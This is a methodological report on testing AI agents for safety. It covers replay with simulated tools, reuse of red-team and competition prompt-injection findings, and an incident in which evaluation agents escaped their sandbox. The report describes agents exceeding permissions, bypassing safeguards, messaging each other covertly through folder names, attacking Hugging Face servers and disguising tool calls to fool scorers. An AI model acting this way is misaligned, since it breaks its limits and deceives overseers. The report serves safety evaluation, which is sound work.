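An outsider with only the rewritten cases would conclude that the training prevents seven in eight failures, but on the originals it prevents three in four. The developer should therefore publish the totals for both sets alongside the rewritten cases. It should also date each case by when the original event happened, not when the case was rewritten.

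## Rebuilding files, tools and services for agent tasks

A developer can replay a chat with little more than the text of the conversation, but to replay a task for the office agent, they also have to restore the customer's mailboxes, calendars and folders as they stood when the customer wrote. The old agent's actions changed some of them, and other people have changed them since. The record shows only the parts that the old agent looked at.

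The developer can't test the candidate on the customer's live systems either. Williams and colleagues point out that this would defeat the purpose of testing before release, because the candidate could leak a file or make a damaging change during the test. The developer therefore has to rebuild what it can and imitate the rest.

### Four ways to answer a tool call

When the candidate calls a tool, the result can come from a container or a tool simulator. A container is an isolated copy of a computing environment where commands really run, while a tool simulator is a language model that generates made-up but plausible results.

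| Source of the result | Works best when | Breaks when |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded results | The candidate makes the same calls as the old agent | The candidate makes a call the old agent never made |
| Container with the files as they stood | Commands need only those files | A command needs the network, an outside database or another person |
| Tool simulator | No real source can answer | An action changes many things and later results have to agree with it |
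| Read-only access to live services | The information changes slowly | The data has changed since, or the agent checks the effect of its own action |

In *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, Vispute and Kadam (2026) propose mock replay, which gives a new model the results recorded when an older model did the same task. In their example, an agent investigates a database that has stopped accepting connections and finds that one of its three servers ran out of memory. A new model receives the same results, and the developer checks whether it reaches the same diagnosis. Repeating the investigation on the live system would give different results, because the system has changed since. But if the new model tries to open a log that the old one never opened, there is no recorded result to give it. Vispute and Kadam have not yet validated the method.

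Recordings work better when the agent can only read data. The tools in *BTS-AgentBench* (2026) query frozen telemetry logs, so a replay can rebuild the tool data and reproduce the benchmark's files exactly. A similar test could show whether the office agent reads a forbidden folder, but not what happens after it deletes one.

A tool simulator can answer any call, but its answers may be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gave seven language models the complete state of a small software environment, a tool call and the tool's own code. Each model had to predict the tool's message and the resulting changes to the state. The models got the state right at least 99% of the time when nothing should have changed, but only 10% to 23% of the time when something should have.

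In cases with three or more changes, four of the models still returned exactly the right message 50% to 64% of the time when they got the state wrong. Suppose the office agent moves a contract into Dana's folder, and the simulator correctly reports the move but fails to update who can read the contract. If the agent later shares the folder, the grader can't tell whether the agent has exposed the contract. The benchmark is strict, since a single wrong timestamp counts as a failure, and these models answered without extended reasoning. Still, a simulator that can run the tool's code in a container doesn't have to predict the code's effects.

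Simulated tools also need to reproduce the real tools' error messages. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compared real and simulated tools for the workplace app Lark on 50 recorded interactions, after restoring the state that preceded each one. A simulator that had only the tools' documentation returned generic errors instead of the server's specific ones. This could change what an agent does next. If an error includes the name of a folder's owner, the agent can ask that person for access, but if the error is only "request failed", the agent may look for another way to open the folder.

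### OpenAI's test of a simulator with four aids

Williams and colleagues combined these approaches in a test on about 120,000 trajectories from OpenAI employees' work with Codex. GPT-5.4 was the original agent, and GPT-5.5 produced a new final turn for each trajectory. A turn runs from the user's message to the agent's closing answer and can include many tool calls. GPT-5.4 also simulated the tools, with four aids.

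The simulator used the original trajectory to return the same result for an identical call and a plausible variation for a similar one. The trajectory also helped it reproduce failures such as a brief loss of connection, which matter because unexpected tool failures often lead agents to misbehave. A container held the code as it stood at the time, and the simulator could run commands there if they needed no network or outside state. A searchable database of calls and responses from other conversations showed what each tool's output normally looks like. The simulator could also query read-only versions of network services.

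The original trajectory helps less when the new model takes a very different path. This is a serious weakness in a safety test, because a new kind of failure is likely to involve actions the old model never took. If the old office agent never searched the staff directory and the new one does, the simulator has to find or invent the directory's contents. If it invents an entry with a private phone number, it gives the agent an opportunity to do harm that an empty directory would not.

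To measure realism, the researchers used another GPT-5.4 model as a discriminator. It read the shared prefix and two versions of the final turn in random order, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four. Each aid that the researchers tested on its own raised this rate, and the benefits appeared to add up.

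A discriminator that guessed at random would pick the simulated version half the time, so a rate of 49.5% means this one had no overall success in telling the two apart. A different discriminator might do better. The researchers had revised the prompts over eight rounds, alternating between improving the simulator and strengthening the discriminator, so the simulator may be fitted to this particular discriminator. The same model also served as both simulator and discriminator, and it may overlook the kinds of mistakes it makes itself.

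An average of 50% can also hide differences between tasks. The discriminator would get the same score if it correctly identified the simulation in 30% of pairs, mistook it for the real run in another 30%, and guessed in the rest. If the first group consisted of tasks involving passwords and permissions, the simulator would be least convincing on the tasks that matter most for safety testing.

The tested agent may notice errors that a judge misses, because the agent has to work with the results. The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises in which language models answered every tool call. According to OpenAI, Astra sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies in the simulation.

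Comparing simulated and real failure rates tests the simulator more directly than asking a judge which run looks real. When GPT-5.4 answered prefixes from its own internal use, the simulated rates for different kinds of misbehaviour were similar to the real ones. This is evidence that the simulator is good enough to estimate those rates, at least for this model and this kind of coding work.

Simulated tools may produce too few failures or too many. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) found consistently higher rates of unsafe behaviour in benchmarks with more realistic environments than in less realistic ones testing similar risks. The benchmarks may also differ in their tasks and graders, so the environment may not explain the whole gap. The survey also cites a false-positive rate of 31.2% for model-simulated tools, so some of the failures they produce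 are not genuine.

### The Codex replay for GPT-6 Astra

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used 54,218 past internal Codex tasks. Each included at least one tool call and had a conversation and workspace that OpenAI could restore. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produced a new final turn for every task. A simulator answered their tool calls and could run code in the rebuilt workspace.

Both models ran in the production Codex harness, the software that gives the model its instructions and handles its tool calls. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) supports this choice. It reports that simulated audits came substantially closer to deployment in realism when they combined a real harness, such as Claude Code, with more computation to choose realistic simulator actions.

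OpenAI's monitor graded each final turn for severity from 0 to 4. The lower levels include overstating confidence or success. Severity 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval or disabling a monitoring system. Severity 4 covers behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan. OpenAI says the monitor has assigned it only by mistake or in synthetic tests.

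| Flags on the same 54,218 tasks | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Severity 1 or 2 | 13.62% | 19.46% |
| Severity 3 or higher | 34 (0.063%) | 73 (0.135%) |
| Severity 4 | 0 | 0 |

Astra received 53% fewer flags at severity 3 or higher, but the size of the reduction is uncertain because the counts are small. The reduction was about 57% on tasks where neither model's reasoning showed signs of evaluation awareness.

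The monitor relies on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI reports in the same system card that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. Some of the reduction could therefore come from failures that the monitor missed. This matters less for highly destructive actions, because OpenAI expects a monitor to recognise many of them without seeing the reasoning.

The published examples show how much the result depends on the simulator. In one, Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In another, it changed a deployment script to get around a safeguard, then tried to deploy unreviewed code. In a third, it added test users directly to a database after it was refused access through the normal route. In the fourth, it gave a scheduled helper broader permissions than the job required. Each example involved a system outside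 the code repository, so a container with only the code could not have reproduced the whole episode. If the simulator refuses requests more often than real services do, the replay will give the agent too many chances to get around a refusal.

GPT-5.6 Sol, the judge, picked the simulated Astra run as the original in 42.6% of pairs. This simulator isn't necessarily worse than the one that scored 49.5%, because the judge, tested model and tasks all differed.

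### Where to cut the trajectory

The cut point is where the recorded prefix ends and the candidate takes over. Suppose a customer asks the old office agent to collect signatures for a contract. The job takes forty tool calls, and on the thirty-first the agent opens a colleague's mailbox without permission. The developer could cut this trajectory in several places.

| Cut | What the replay tests | Main weakness |
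|---|---|---|
| At the customer's request | Whether the candidate exceeds its permissions anywhere in the task | The candidate may soon leave the recorded path |
| Just before call 31 | Whether it opens the mailbox in the same circumstances | The old agent made the choices that led there |
| Just after call 31 | Whether it reports the breach or makes use of it | The candidate did not commit the breach |

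A replay that tests the office developer's claim that the agent fails in at most 1% of tasks has to start at the customer's request. If it starts later, it misses any breach the candidate would have committed before that point. Starting just before known failures is useful for checking whether a new version repeats them, but the resulting failure rate is weak evidence of the failure rate in ordinary tasks. Likewise, OpenAI's Auto-review test shows how an agent responds to a denial but not how often it provokes one.

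The cutting rule should be part of the written claim. Otherwise, a developer could try several cut points and report the one with the lowest failure rate.

### Prefixes written by another model

With a late cut, the candidate continues from another agent's decisions. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters in a stock-trading simulation. The agents' instructions were to maximise profit, but messages during the run pressed them to reduce emissions instead. Every model except the older GPT-4o mini kept to the profit goal for 30 steps, with only minor fluctuations.

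The researchers then had the newer models continue a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted towards the emissions goal. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. The reasoning versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually identified the correct goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it. A developer who counted these runs as failures would conclude that several models abandon their instructions, although the same models had followed them when they started from the beginning.

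Menon and colleagues deliberately chose a run that had gone wrong, so the effect should be smaller in a random sample of real work. Their second simulation, set in an emergency room, showed that the effect also depended heavily on the environment. Conversely, a good prefix may make a weak model look better. An earlier study of goal drift, *Technical Report* (2025), found that GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although most of the individual differences were not statistically significant.

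In the ChatGPT study, Williams and colleagues estimate that a perfect replay environment would have reduced the error in the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 from a factor of 21 to about 2.5. The older model's prefixes were therefore not the main cause of the largest errors, but prefixes may matter more for agents, because an older agent's actions leave behind changed files and open permissions as well as text.

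The office developer can look for this effect by separating its prefixes according to what the old agent had already done. In the earlier example, the agent with safety training exceeded its permissions in 60 of 20,000 replayed requests, or 0.3%. Suppose 45 of those failures came from 1,000 prefixes in which the old agent had already overstepped, and 15 from the other 19,000. The failure rates are then 4.5% and about 0.08%. If the new agent's own work would produce such compromised prefixes only 1% of the time instead of 5%, its expected failure rate is

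0.01 × 4.5% + 0.99 × 0.08% ≈ 0.12%.

This assumes that the new agent behaves the same way after its own breaches as it does after the old agent's. The developer has to run some tasks from the beginning to estimate the 1%.

### Errors that build up over a long run

A replay of one turn can include many tool calls, but an agent may work for hours over many turns. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied long runs with a deliberately simple task. Models were given a list of words, each with a number, and had to keep a running total as the words came up. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step, but within 15 turns more than half of its runs contained an error.

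If a model succeeds at each step with probability p, independently of the other steps, it completes t steps without an error with probability pᵗ, so even a small error rate can make a long run likely to fail. But Sinha and colleagues found that the error rate rose during a run. When they put more errors into the history, the models made more mistakes later, including the larger models. Models that reasoned before answering largely avoided this effect. The decline also depends on the task. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that a simple written counter kept working where the running total failed.

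These are arithmetic mistakes, and safety failures may not grow at the same rate. But one breach can still lead to others, as with the password the office agent saved in its notes.

Suppose the office agent exceeds its permissions in 0.05% of steps at the start of a run. If that rate stays constant, the chance of at least one breach in 300 steps is 1 − 0.9995³⁰⁰, or about 14%. If the rate rises steadily to 0.25% by the last step, the chance is about 36%. Regenerating one early step would give the same estimate of 0.05% in both cases. Sampling later steps helps, but their prefixes contain the old agent's mistakes rather than those the new agent would have made.

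The developer therefore needs some complete runs, even if only a few hundred, and has to check the simulated environment from start to finish in each. *Memphis* (2026) describes a simulated task based on a model's real-world attempt. An auditor read every call to the simulator, and no audit found an error that had probably changed the outcome. But the simulated technicians who did the wiring were unrealistically punctual, keeping all 20 of their promised times. The audits could not flag this because each technician had behaved as its entry in the simulation specified. Similarly, if colleagues in an office simulation always reply on time, the agent won't face the delays that might lead it to act without permission.

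## Reusing red-team and bug-bounty findings

Few customers try to make the office agent misbehave, so replaying their requests shows little about how it responds to someone who does. Developers get examples of these attempts from their own red teams, public competitions and bounty programmes. For agents, many of the examples are prompt injections, text meant to make the agent act against its instructions or its user's interests. An indirect injection is placed in something the agent reads while working, such as an email or a web page.

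Bounties yield relatively few findings. OpenAI's security bounty rewarded 409 vulnerabilities in its first three years, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. In March 2026, OpenAI added a Safety Bug Bounty that also covers agents taking harmful actions, whether or not an attacker is involved (OpenAI, 2026).

Other programmes have a narrower target. According to Claude Help Center's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that works across a wide range of harmful requests, in this case about biological threats. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) asked vetted red-teamers for a single prompt that gets answers to five biology questions. Participants in both programmes must keep their findings confidential, so outside evaluators can't build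 a test set from them.

### Competitions that produce thousands of attacks

Public competitions produce far more data. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes one that the company Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their written policies, and more than 62,000 of those attempts succeeded. The agents ran on 22 models in 44 scenarios with simulated tools. Participants competed for $171,800 in prizes and didn't know which model they were attacking. Automated judges assessed the attempts, and human experts could hear appeals.

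Dividing successes by attempts gives a rate of about 3.4%, but Zou and colleagues report an average of 12.7% because they measure success per user session. Indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct ones in 5.7%.

To make a benchmark, the researchers filtered the successful attacks with a stricter automated judge. They then sampled up to five for each pair of model and scenario, which prevents the weakest models from supplying most of the cases, and ended up with 4,700 attacks. When they ran these on 19 models, one attack per scenario caused violations in 20% to 60% of scenarios, and ten per scenario caused violations in nearly all scenarios for most models. The attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which were not targets in the competition.

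Attacks that beat a robust model tended to work on weaker ones too, and models from the same developer shared weaknesses. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up competition in which 464 participants produced 8,648 successful attacks on 13 models. The 44 benchmark attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of the benchmark attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus 4.5. A developer could therefore report almost no failures for a fairly robust agent by testing it with attacks developed against a weak one.

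In the follow-up, attacks succeeded in 2.5% of attempts on coding agents but 4.8% on agents using other kinds of tools. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios, which they built from real transcripts, may look more like the models' safety-training data. If so, safety training carries over less well to less familiar settings. But participants chose which scenarios to attack, so the difference may partly reflect where they focused their effort.

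*LLMail-Inject*, a dataset from a challenge that began in December 2024, is more useful for building a held-out set because it includes details about each attempt. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) simulated an email assistant, and participants wrote emails to try to make it send an unauthorised message. An email succeeded only if it reached the assistant, got past the defences and triggered the exact tool call required. The 839 participants made 461,640 submissions, which contained 208,095 different prompts. Each record includes an anonymous team number, a timestamp, the model and defence, and the stages the email passed.

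The organisers ran the challenge in two phases and blocked close variants of earlier attacks in the second. One text classifier detected 60.4% of the emails that triggered the tool in the first phase but only 42.5% in the second. Another detector, which uses a model's internal activations, detected 76.1% in the first phase and 89.6% in the second, so the later attacks weren't harder for every defence to detect.

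Abdelnabi and colleagues also replayed attacks on models that were not in the challenge. Meta SecAlign 70B, which Meta trained specifically to resist prompt injection, failed 32% of the time, compared with less than 5% on existing benchmarks. This is good evidence that resistance to a benchmark's few attack templates doesn't fully carry over to attacks written by hundreds of people. But the dataset covers essentially one kind of harm, because nearly every attack has the same goal.

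### Regression tests and held-out tests

A developer can reuse attacks in a regression set, to check whether old failures have returned, or in a held-out set, to check whether safety training extends to attacks it did not include. A finding can move from the held-out set to the regression set but not back.

Suppose the developer freezes the office agent in July, and in August someone reports that a forged message from the IT department makes it share a payroll folder. The report is a held-out case for that version. In September, the developer trains the next version on this attack, and the new version refuses the forged message. This is evidence that the patch works, but it doesn't show whether the new version would refuse a forged message from the finance director, let alone resist an unrelated attack.

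OpenAI used both kinds of testing for GPT-6 Astra. Its safety overview describes regression tests on jailbreaks from previous testing periods, along with new rounds of automated red-teaming by OpenAI's latest internal attackers. Passing the regression tests means known weaknesses have stayed fixed. Results on the new attacks are better evidence of transfer, but how much better depends on whether OpenAI trained the model on data from earlier versions of the same attackers.

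In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests that were not refused therefore fell by about 79%, from 41% to 8.5%. As with the fixed jailbreak prompts in the system card, part of that reduction may reflect which models the attackers had targeted.

### Why an unchanged model seems to improve

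A model's responses vary, so a prompt that causes a failure once may not do so again. Suppose a red team tries 1,000 prompts once each. For 100 of them the agent fails with probability 0.8, and for the other 900 with probability 0.05. The expected number of failures is 80 from the first group and 45 from the second, or 125 in total.

The team keeps those 125 prompts as its test set and runs them again on the same agent. The expected failure rate is

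(80 × 0.8 + 45 × 0.05) ÷ 125 = 66.25 ÷ 125 = 53%.

The set includes only prompts that caused a failure the first time, so the failure rate appears to have fallen from 100% to 53% even though nobody changed the agent. If each prompt has its own probability p of causing a failure, the expected rate on the second run is the average of p² divided by the average of p. This equals 100% only if every prompt that can cause a failure always does.

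The size of the drop depends on how many tries each prompt had before it entered the set.

| Rule for keeping a prompt | Prompts kept | Failure rate when the same agent runs them again |
|---|---|---|
| It failed on a single try | 125 | 53% |
| It failed at least once in 20 tries | 677 | 16% |
| It failed once, then at least twice in three more tries | 72 | 80% |

With 20 tries, most of the weak prompts succeed at least once by luck. This can easily happen in a competition like the one run by Dziemian and colleagues, where participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, so they could repeat an attempt until it worked. Retesting each prompt before adding it reduces the effect, but also removes nearly all the prompts that succeed only occasionally, which caused 45 of the agent's 125 original failures.

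Real attacks show the same pattern. Dziemian and colleagues reran a sample of 2,679 successful attacks, including on the models those attacks had originally beaten. For the Claude and GPT models, at least half of the attacks that had originally beaten each model worked on it again. A developer who had released an update between the two runs could easily have attributed the failures, up to half of the attacks, to the update.

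The remedy is to rerun the old agent alongside the new one. If the new agent fails on 20% of the 125 prompts, the failure rate has fallen by 62% (from 53% to 20%), not 80% (from 100% to 20%). OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, the baseline in the study by Williams and colleagues, also consist of past failures, so the same caution applies when comparing an older model with a newer one.

Rerunning the old agent doesn't remove all the bias, because the prompts still target its particular weaknesses. Suppose the new agent is just as vulnerable overall, but its 100 weak prompts are a different random selection from the same 1,000. The new agent will fail on 12.5% of the 125 prompts, while the old agent fails on 53%. The new agent's failure rate will therefore appear 76% lower, even though both agents fail equally often on the full set.

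The same problem affects one of the published comparisons. On the 2,679 attacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 45% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 16%. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro had been in the competition, so some of the attacks were included because they had worked on it. The benchmark allows up to nine attacks per model for each of 41 scenarios, so at most 369 were chosen this way. Even if all 369 worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro again, it failed on about 36% of the rest, and Gemini 3 Pro can't have failed on more than about 19% of them. Selection therefore explains only part of the difference, and Gemini 3 Pro seems to resist these attacks better, although nobody had yet tried to find new ones against it.

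The bias can also be in the opposite direction. Bounty hunters attack the released agent, which has had its safety training, so their findings include only the attacks that the training failed to stop. If the office developer uses only those findings to compare the agent with a version that has had no safety training, the training will look less effective than it is.

### Splitting by technique and by finder

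Thousands of successful attacks may amount to a few techniques in different words. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports that researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, separately on attacks from two automated tools. One tool had produced 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. Against new attacks, the model trained on the larger collection failed on as many as 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the other. The larger collection led to the weaker defence in three of four such tests, though the numbers are small and the researchers had picked the 40 tasks because they were known weak spots. The researchers attribute the result at least partly to the tools reusing whatever had worked.

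Repetition causes a different problem in a test set. Suppose the office developer has 600 findings, with 100 from each of five techniques and two from each of 50 others. The developer trains the agent on a random half and tests it on the rest. Assume the trained agent resists every technique it has seen but fails on 60% of attacks that use an unfamiliar one.

About 250 of the 300 test cases will use one of the five common techniques, all of which also appear in the training half. Of the other 50, about 25 will have a matching case in the training half. Only the remaining 25 are unfamiliar, and the agent fails on 15 of them, for an overall failure rate of 5%. If the developer instead keeps all cases of each technique in the same half, the failure rate is 60%, and this is the figure that is relevant to transfer.

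A split by attack family keeps all attacks that share a technique on the same side. Deciding what counts as a family takes some judgement. Dziemian and colleagues sorted their attempts into 27 strategies, but the average attempt used about four of them. An attack that combines a trained technique with a held-out one doesn't belong cleanly on either side. The safest choice is to leave it out of the main result and report it separately.

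Splitting by finder accounts for similarities that the labels don't capture, since people tend to reuse their own methods. Dziemian and colleagues identified five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked across several scenarios and models. Four of these groups each came from a single person. The largest contained 63 attacks and covered 21 of the 41 scenarios. The fifth group came from nine people, so splitting by finder alone could have put some of its attacks in the training set and others in the test set. Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend splitting their dataset by team and phase for the same reason.

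The developer should also remove near-duplicates within the test set. The competition's organisers removed only exact copies for the same model and scenario, so copies that differ by a single character could remain. Comparing numerical representations of the texts' meaning finds more duplicates, though it can still miss the same trick in very different words. One technique may still have many more cases than another. Calculating the failure rate for each technique and then averaging those rates gives every technique equal weight.

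### Testing each finding before patching it

A late date helps with these findings, as it does with ordinary usage. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds of Gray Swan's indirect-injection competition in the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, then in April, June, July and August. The August round came after the office agent was frozen, but its attacks may reuse older techniques, so the developer needs to record each attack's family as well as its date.

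Anyone reusing the attacks as a test also needs to know who received them, because a developer may have trained on the ones it was given. Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating developer the data on its own models and on open-weight models, and gave the full dataset to the UK and US government institutes. An institute could therefore test a developer's next model with attacks on other companies' closed models, after removing any that resemble the ones the developer received. Anthropic's bounty terms allow the company to use submissions for model development, so it may have trained a later Claude model on them.

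The office developer can't keep a finding sealed as a test case if that leaves customers exposed to an attack. But as soon as a report arrives, the developer can have a separate team run it several times on each of two versions, the frozen agent and the one without safety training, and store the results. The team then passes the report to the people who will write the patch, and the case joins the regression set. This gives every finding one use as a held-out case and delays the fix by no more than a few hours.

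Those results are still biased because people found the original failures by attacking the trained agent, so the developer also needs fresh attempts against both versions. Suppose it hires 30 red-teamers and gives each 40 attempts at each version, in random order and without telling them which version they are attacking.

| Result | Without safety training | With safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts, out of 1,200 | 180 (15%) | 72 (6%) |
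| Red-teamers who succeeded at least once, out of 30 | 27 (90%) | 21 (70%) |

The training prevents 60% of the attempts that would otherwise succeed, but most of the red-teamers still get through eventually. Abdelnabi and colleagues prefer to count by team rather than by attempt, because the rate per attempt depends on where people spend their time. For example, a team that repeats a failed idea 500 times lowers that rate without making the agent any safer.

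Fresh attempts can find failures that a fixed collection misses. The researchers in the Qwen experiment also built their own defence, and existing attacks got past it less than 0.5% of the time on a standard benchmark. Attackers who revised their attempts about 250 times succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 known weak spots. The tasks differ, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but the benchmark result would have been a poor guide to what a persistent attacker could do. Attackers also adapt in the months after a release, so even fresh attempts go out of date.

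### What the money rewards, and who collects it

People look for failures that somebody will pay for. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty requires a hijacking attack on an agent to work at least 50% of the time. In the earlier example, none of the 900 prompts with a 5% failure rate would qualify, although they caused more than a third of the failures. OpenAI also wants issues with clear steps to fix them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*. A general tendency to overstep permissions slightly near a deadline has no such fix, so a finder has little reason to document it.

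Payments also affect when findings arrive and which products they concern. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that OpenAI more than quadrupled typical rewards for medium to critical security findings and created bonus pools for newly launched features. An increase in reports about a new feature may therefore only mean that more people are testing it. In the competition run by Zou and colleagues, prizes for speed and for the number of successes gave participants a reason to reuse a working attack in as many scenarios as possible.

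Paying for each finding separately can hide what the findings have in common. Elad Meged of Novee Security reported a series of flaws in the default setup of an Anthropic coding agent, and Anthropic paid for and fixed each one. In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026), he argues that such bounties make an issue look closed when the underlying exposure remains. In a test set, his reports would probably belong to one family. A developer who trained an agent on some of them and tested it on the others would measure how well the agent had learned one person's approach to one weakness.

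Skill is also very unevenly distributed. Dziemian and colleagues found that a few participants had a disproportionate influence on their results. Participants could also see the whole conversation up to the attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, which real attackers usually wouldn't. The researchers therefore treat their success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. They also asked some companies to turn off protective filters that normally run alongside the model. Rates from such a competition are therefore mainly useful for comparing agents under the same conditions.

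Competitions and benchmarks also increasingly overlap. Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker with 17 benchmarks and draws on a community of more than 23,000 red-teamers to develop them. Outsiders can use the public results to compare models, but a model may score well only because its developer has already received similar attacks from the same community. The scores would be better evidence of transfer if each came with a list of the competition rounds whose data the developer had received.

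For the office developer, the largest gap is that nearly all of these cases involve someone trying to trick the agent, while its safety training is mainly about what it does when breaking a rule would make an ordinary task easier to finish. Resistance to forged emails is weak evidence that the agent will leave an administrator's password alone when nobody is attacking it. OpenAI's safety bounty does accept other harmful actions by agents if the harm is plausible and material, but a finder first has to notice the behaviour and reproduce it. Such failures are more likely to come to light when an agent causes real damage.

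## Turning incidents into test cases

To turn an incident into a test, an evaluator gathers evidence about what happened, works out which conditions produced the behaviour, and rebuilds those conditions safely. The evaluator then checks that the original model fails in the rebuilt scenario, and creates variations of the scenario. The best-documented case so far is the attack that OpenAI's agents carried out in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

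### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was using the ExploitGym benchmark to measure how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model could exploit software flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities. In each of the benchmark's 898 tasks, an agent has to turn a known flaw into a working attack and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through Artifactory, a package server that many sandboxes shared.

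In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes how agents exploited a flaw in Artifactory on 8 July to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they used login credentials accidentally exposed online and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run commands on 41 of its production dataset workers. They also downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

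Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how agents that should have been isolated from one another left messages in Artifactory's folder names. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

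### What a public report contains and what a test needs

The public record of this incident is unusually full. OpenAI (2026) published a first notice on 21 July, and two reports followed on 26 August. OpenAI's report has 37 pages and the one by METR and Redwood has 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Most incidents are documented in much less detail. An entry in the AI Incident Database, a public collection based largely on news stories, typically gives a date, a short description, the organisations involved and links to press coverage.

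| What a test needs | Typical database entry | Reports on the Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model and settings | Product name | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unnamed research model, with some safeguards off |
| Instructions and tools | Rarely | A general description |
| Full trajectories | No | Excerpts, including at most thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning in METR's report |
| Starting state of files and services | No | The main flaws and how agents used them |
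| Comparable runs in which nothing went wrong | No | Not in METR's sample |
| Dates | Day of the event or of the news story | A table accurate to the minute |

Legal reporting duties don't fill these gaps. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, but most categories of incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the reports are exempt from public-records requests. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to regulators, but neither law requires developers to publish trajectories.

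The lack of ordinary runs matters most when an evaluator is trying to work out causes. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, but METR's roughly 1,300 transcripts come only from agents that used the message board. Even if every one of those transcripts contains a failed first attempt, the failure may not explain what the agents did next, because nearly all agents may fail at first. To check, an evaluator needs transcripts from agents that had the same tasks and stayed within bounds.

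Transcripts can also be wrong. METR found that agents had successfully disguised some of their tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, by running a different command from the one shown. All the disguises it saw were small. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors see. Both findings may be true, since an unaltered log can still show a different command from the one the computer ran. Comparing transcripts with the servers' own records would reveal these substitutions.

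The investigations differ on what the agents wanted. OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions online, while METR concludes that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the automated scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had found a way to generate the flag for any task. But they wrongly assumed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in an unintended way, so they looked for ways to fool it. A test that offers the agent a stolen flag therefore presents a different temptation from one in which the agent already has the flag and wants to hide how it got it.

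### Separating the conditions from the details

OpenAI attributes the behaviour to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistence over long runs, and messages from other agents. The evidence for the role of impossible tasks is strong. The 898 tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. If OpenAI counted each task once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

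Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to use the board. But an agent with an impossible task works longer, so an evaluator can't tell from the records alone how much of the effect comes from the task and how much from the length of the run. To find out, the evaluator can rebuild the scenario and change one thing at a time. Suppose the evaluator runs the original model 200 times in each of the following versions.

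| Version | Runs in which the model attacks a forbidden system |
|---|---|
| Full rebuild | 110 (55%) |
| Names of the software and companies changed | 106 (53%) |
| Task made solvable | 14 (7%) |
| Reasoning budget cut to a quarter | 44 (22%) |
| No traces of other agents | 84 (42%) |

The names are incidental, since a difference of 2 percentage points could easily be chance. The impossible task matters most. Removing one condition at a time can still mislead if either of two conditions can cause the behavior on its own. For example, an agent might attack because a previous attempt failed or because another agent suggested it. Removing only one would barely change the result, so the evaluator should also remove suspected causes in pairs.

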